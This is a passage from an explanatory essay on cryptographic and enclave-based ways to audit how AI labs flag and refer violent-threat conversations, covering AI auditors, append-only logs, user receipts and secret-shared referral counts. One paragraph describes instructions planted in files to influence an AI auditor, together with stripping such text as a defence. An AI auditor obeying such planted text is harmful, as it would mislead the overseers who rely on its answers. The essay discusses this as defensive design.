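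Remote attestation certifies only which model and criteria the agency used, and that nobody changed the document or the score. It "does not certify that the model made a good decision", as Bicakci writes.

### An AI auditor that reads the files

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) adds an AI auditor to the enclave design. The auditor searches an organisation's private files to answer an outsider's questions, and replies only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The outsider never sees the files or the auditor's reasoning. Every request and answer goes into a chain of fingerprints that both the auditor and the organisation sign, so neither can later deny what the auditor read.

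For a lab, the private files could be its criteria, flags and reviewers' notes. An outsider could ask whether every dismissed case has a written reason, or whether the reasons match the criteria. A confidential human auditor would ask the same questions, but the AI auditor could read thousands of files without retaining or disclosing their contents.

Rowstron tested the system on the published code of 21 computer science papers, treating the code as private. For each paper, the auditor was asked whether the code implemented the paper and whether it had probably produced the paper's results. The auditor's answers led to a clear yes in 37 of the 42 cases. Rowstron inspected the other five, and the doubts seemed justified. When Rowstron paired each codebase with the wrong paper, all 42 results were correctly no.

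The auditor was much less reliable on questions of judgement. Three questions concerned only the code, including whether it was complete and whether it was good enough for real products. Swapping the paper should not have changed those answers, but 18 of the 63 did change. Rowstron thought most of these were borderline. Whether a threat is imminent is often borderline too, so a single answer from such an auditor would not prove that a reviewer was wrong.

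Some answers seem to have been clearly wrong. In one case, the system accepted a codebase as complete even though a second AI tool, with full access, found only empty outlines. An audit of referrals should therefore include several differently worded versions of each question, and a human auditor should review any case where the answers are inconsistent.

Answers to an outsider's questions can reveal the rule. Rowstron limits each session to about 40 questions. Each answer has four possible values, or two bits, so an outsider can learn at most about 80 bits per session. That is too few to extract a long encryption key, but a two-decimal cut-off contains less than seven bits. Seven questions, starting with "Is the cut-off above 0.50?", would be enough to find it. Rowstron suggests letting the organisation approve questions in advance. This would prevent such a search, but it would also let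 a lab reject awkward questions. A neutral body could approve them instead.

### The chip maker, the machine's owner and the AI

Anyone who relies on an enclave has to trust the company that made its chip. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' chips, so that outsiders can choose which certificate to trust. But each extra chip adds to the risk of a leak, because breaking any one of them could reveal the classifier or the test questions.

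Enclaves have repeatedly proved vulnerable to attack. Schnabl and colleagues cited attacks published up to early 2025, including some that observe a chip's side effects and others that interfere with how it handles memory. In 2026 Rowstron warned that enclaves remain vulnerable to attacks that infer secrets from timing, power use or the way a processor runs instructions before it knows they are needed. An attack that exposed an enclave's memory could reveal the criteria to evaders, and one that exposed its signing key could let a lab forge certificates. Because the certificate covers the chip's built-in software, outsiders can reject versions with known faults, but they can't screen for faults that nobody has reported.

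Someone with physical access to the computer has the best chance of attacking an enclave. If the lab runs the audit on its own machines, the people with that access work for the company being audited. The audit would be safer on a machine in the auditor's building or at a cloud company with no stake in the result.

An AI auditor adds its own risks, because the files it reads can contain instructions meant to influence it. A lab could plant them, and so could a user, since the files include conversations. Rowstron's chain of fingerprints preserves evidence of such an attempt but does not prevent it. Bicakci's design strips hidden text from documents and records anything suspicious for human auditors.

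Rowstron's experiment did not fully test the privacy protection. Rowstron simulated the enclave because the computer lacked suitable hardware, and the auditor sent what it read to a Google model outside the enclave. That is harmless for published code, but doing the same with private conversations about violence would give them to another company. Running a smaller model inside the enclave would avoid this, but it would probably judge less well.

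### How the methods meet the four requirements

| What the lab must show | Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs | Enclaves | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| It fixed the rule in advance | Yes, including written criteria | Yes, by recording the criteria's fingerprint with a date | A public place that accepts one version at a time |
| It follows the rule | Yes for software; for people, only that it acted on signed judgements | Yes for software; an AI auditor can give an opinion on people's decisions | A check on whether reviewers judged well |
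| Its records are complete | Only for records it has committed to | Only for files it supplies | A log that includes every conversation |
| The rule is good enough | Only a result on a chosen test | Only a result on a chosen test | Good tests and evidence from real cases |

Kroll and colleagues acknowledged that proving a program matches its specification does not establish whether the specification is good policy. But they showed that a proof can cover some useful properties, such as that a person's score would stay the same if their gender were different. A lab could similarly prove that a user's score would not change if their religion were different.

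Kim (2017) replied in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that such tools cannot prevent discrimination by themselves, because its causes often lie in society and not in the code. For example, a classifier might treat one group's slang as threatening because the people who labelled its training examples did. Even if the lab proved that it had applied the same cut-off to everyone, that group would still face more false alarms.

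Proving how a lab trained its classifier might expose some of these problems, but the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes this as substantially harder than proving a single decision. Researchers have done it for decision trees, a simple kind of model, by proving that the training respected a fairness constraint.

### Logs that expose deletions

Completeness needs a different tool, because a lab can produce flawless proofs about the cases it chooses to include. Kroll and colleagues pointed out that ordinary computer logs are just files, which anyone with access can rewrite. An append-only log makes rewriting visible by including the previous fingerprint in each new one:

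*h<sub>i</sub>* = fingerprint of (*h<sub>i−1</sub>*, entry *i*).

If someone alters or removes entry 3, every later fingerprint changes. The lab publishes the latest fingerprint each day, and anyone who saved an earlier one can check that the lab has only added entries since. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (2017) proposed a similar system on a public blockchain, in which both the records and the rules they must satisfy stay secret but nobody can backdate an entry.

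A lab could log a cryptographic commitment to every conversation, and then to each flag, review, dismissal and referral. It could then prove that every flag led to a recorded decision and publish how many cases reached each step. Outsiders need those counts to interpret the number of referrals. An auditor could sample from the whole log, and the lab could not quietly delete a dismissed case after an attack.

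The log should not show outsiders which conversations the lab flagged. If a flagged conversation produced three entries and a harmless one produced one, an evader might learn whether theirs was flagged. The lab could give every conversation the same number of entries, with sealed blanks for steps that did not happen. The lab would also have to be able to delete old conversations without breaking the log. The 2017 proposal allows deletions that leave a record.

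### Receipts for users

A log exposes deletions, but not conversations that the lab never entered. Users need receipts to detect those omissions. At the end of each conversation, the lab would send the user's device a signed receipt containing a fingerprint of the full exchange and its place in the log. The device could later request proof that the entry was there. If the fingerprints form a tree, with each one above the bottom level combining two below it, a proof for one conversation among 100 million needs only about 27 fingerprints.

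Even if only a few users check, they can catch large omissions. If 1% of users check at random and the lab leaves out 300 conversations, there is a 95% chance that at least one user notices. If it leaves out only ten, the chance falls to about 10%.

Users who plan violence are unlikely to check their receipts, and theirs are the conversations a lab would most want to hide after an attack. But police or a court could check the receipts on an attacker's seized phone, and an auditor could check every receipt issued to its test accounts. Every user should get the same kind of receipt, however the lab judged the conversation, so that evaders learn nothing from it.

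Receipts would also help people whom a lab reports if the file omits the chatbot's replies, as the Brazilian defendant's lawyer alleges. A defendant who still had a copy of the replies could use a signed receipt for the full exchange to prove that they were genuine. Schnabl and colleagues' system already produces a similar certificate, which links a user's prompt, the answer and the audited model. The user can show it to a regulator.

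Receipts cannot confirm what a lab sent to the police, but the police have their own records. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* describes a system for secret court-ordered surveillance in which judges, police and companies each publish commitments to what they did. They prove that their actions are consistent and jointly calculate totals without showing one another their individual figures.

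Suppose three police forces received 12, 7 and 5 referrals from a lab. Each splits its number into three random parts, keeps one and gives one to each of the others:

| Police force | Part for A | Part for B | Part for C | Referrals (secret) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | −31 | 3 | 12 |
| B | −15 | 20 | 2 | 7 |
| C | 8 | 6 | −9 | 5 |
| Published sum | 33 | −5 | −4 | 24 |

Each force adds up the parts it holds and publishes only that sum. The three sums total 24, but no force has revealed its own count. If the lab claimed 30 referrals to these forces, either it exaggerated or six reports went missing.
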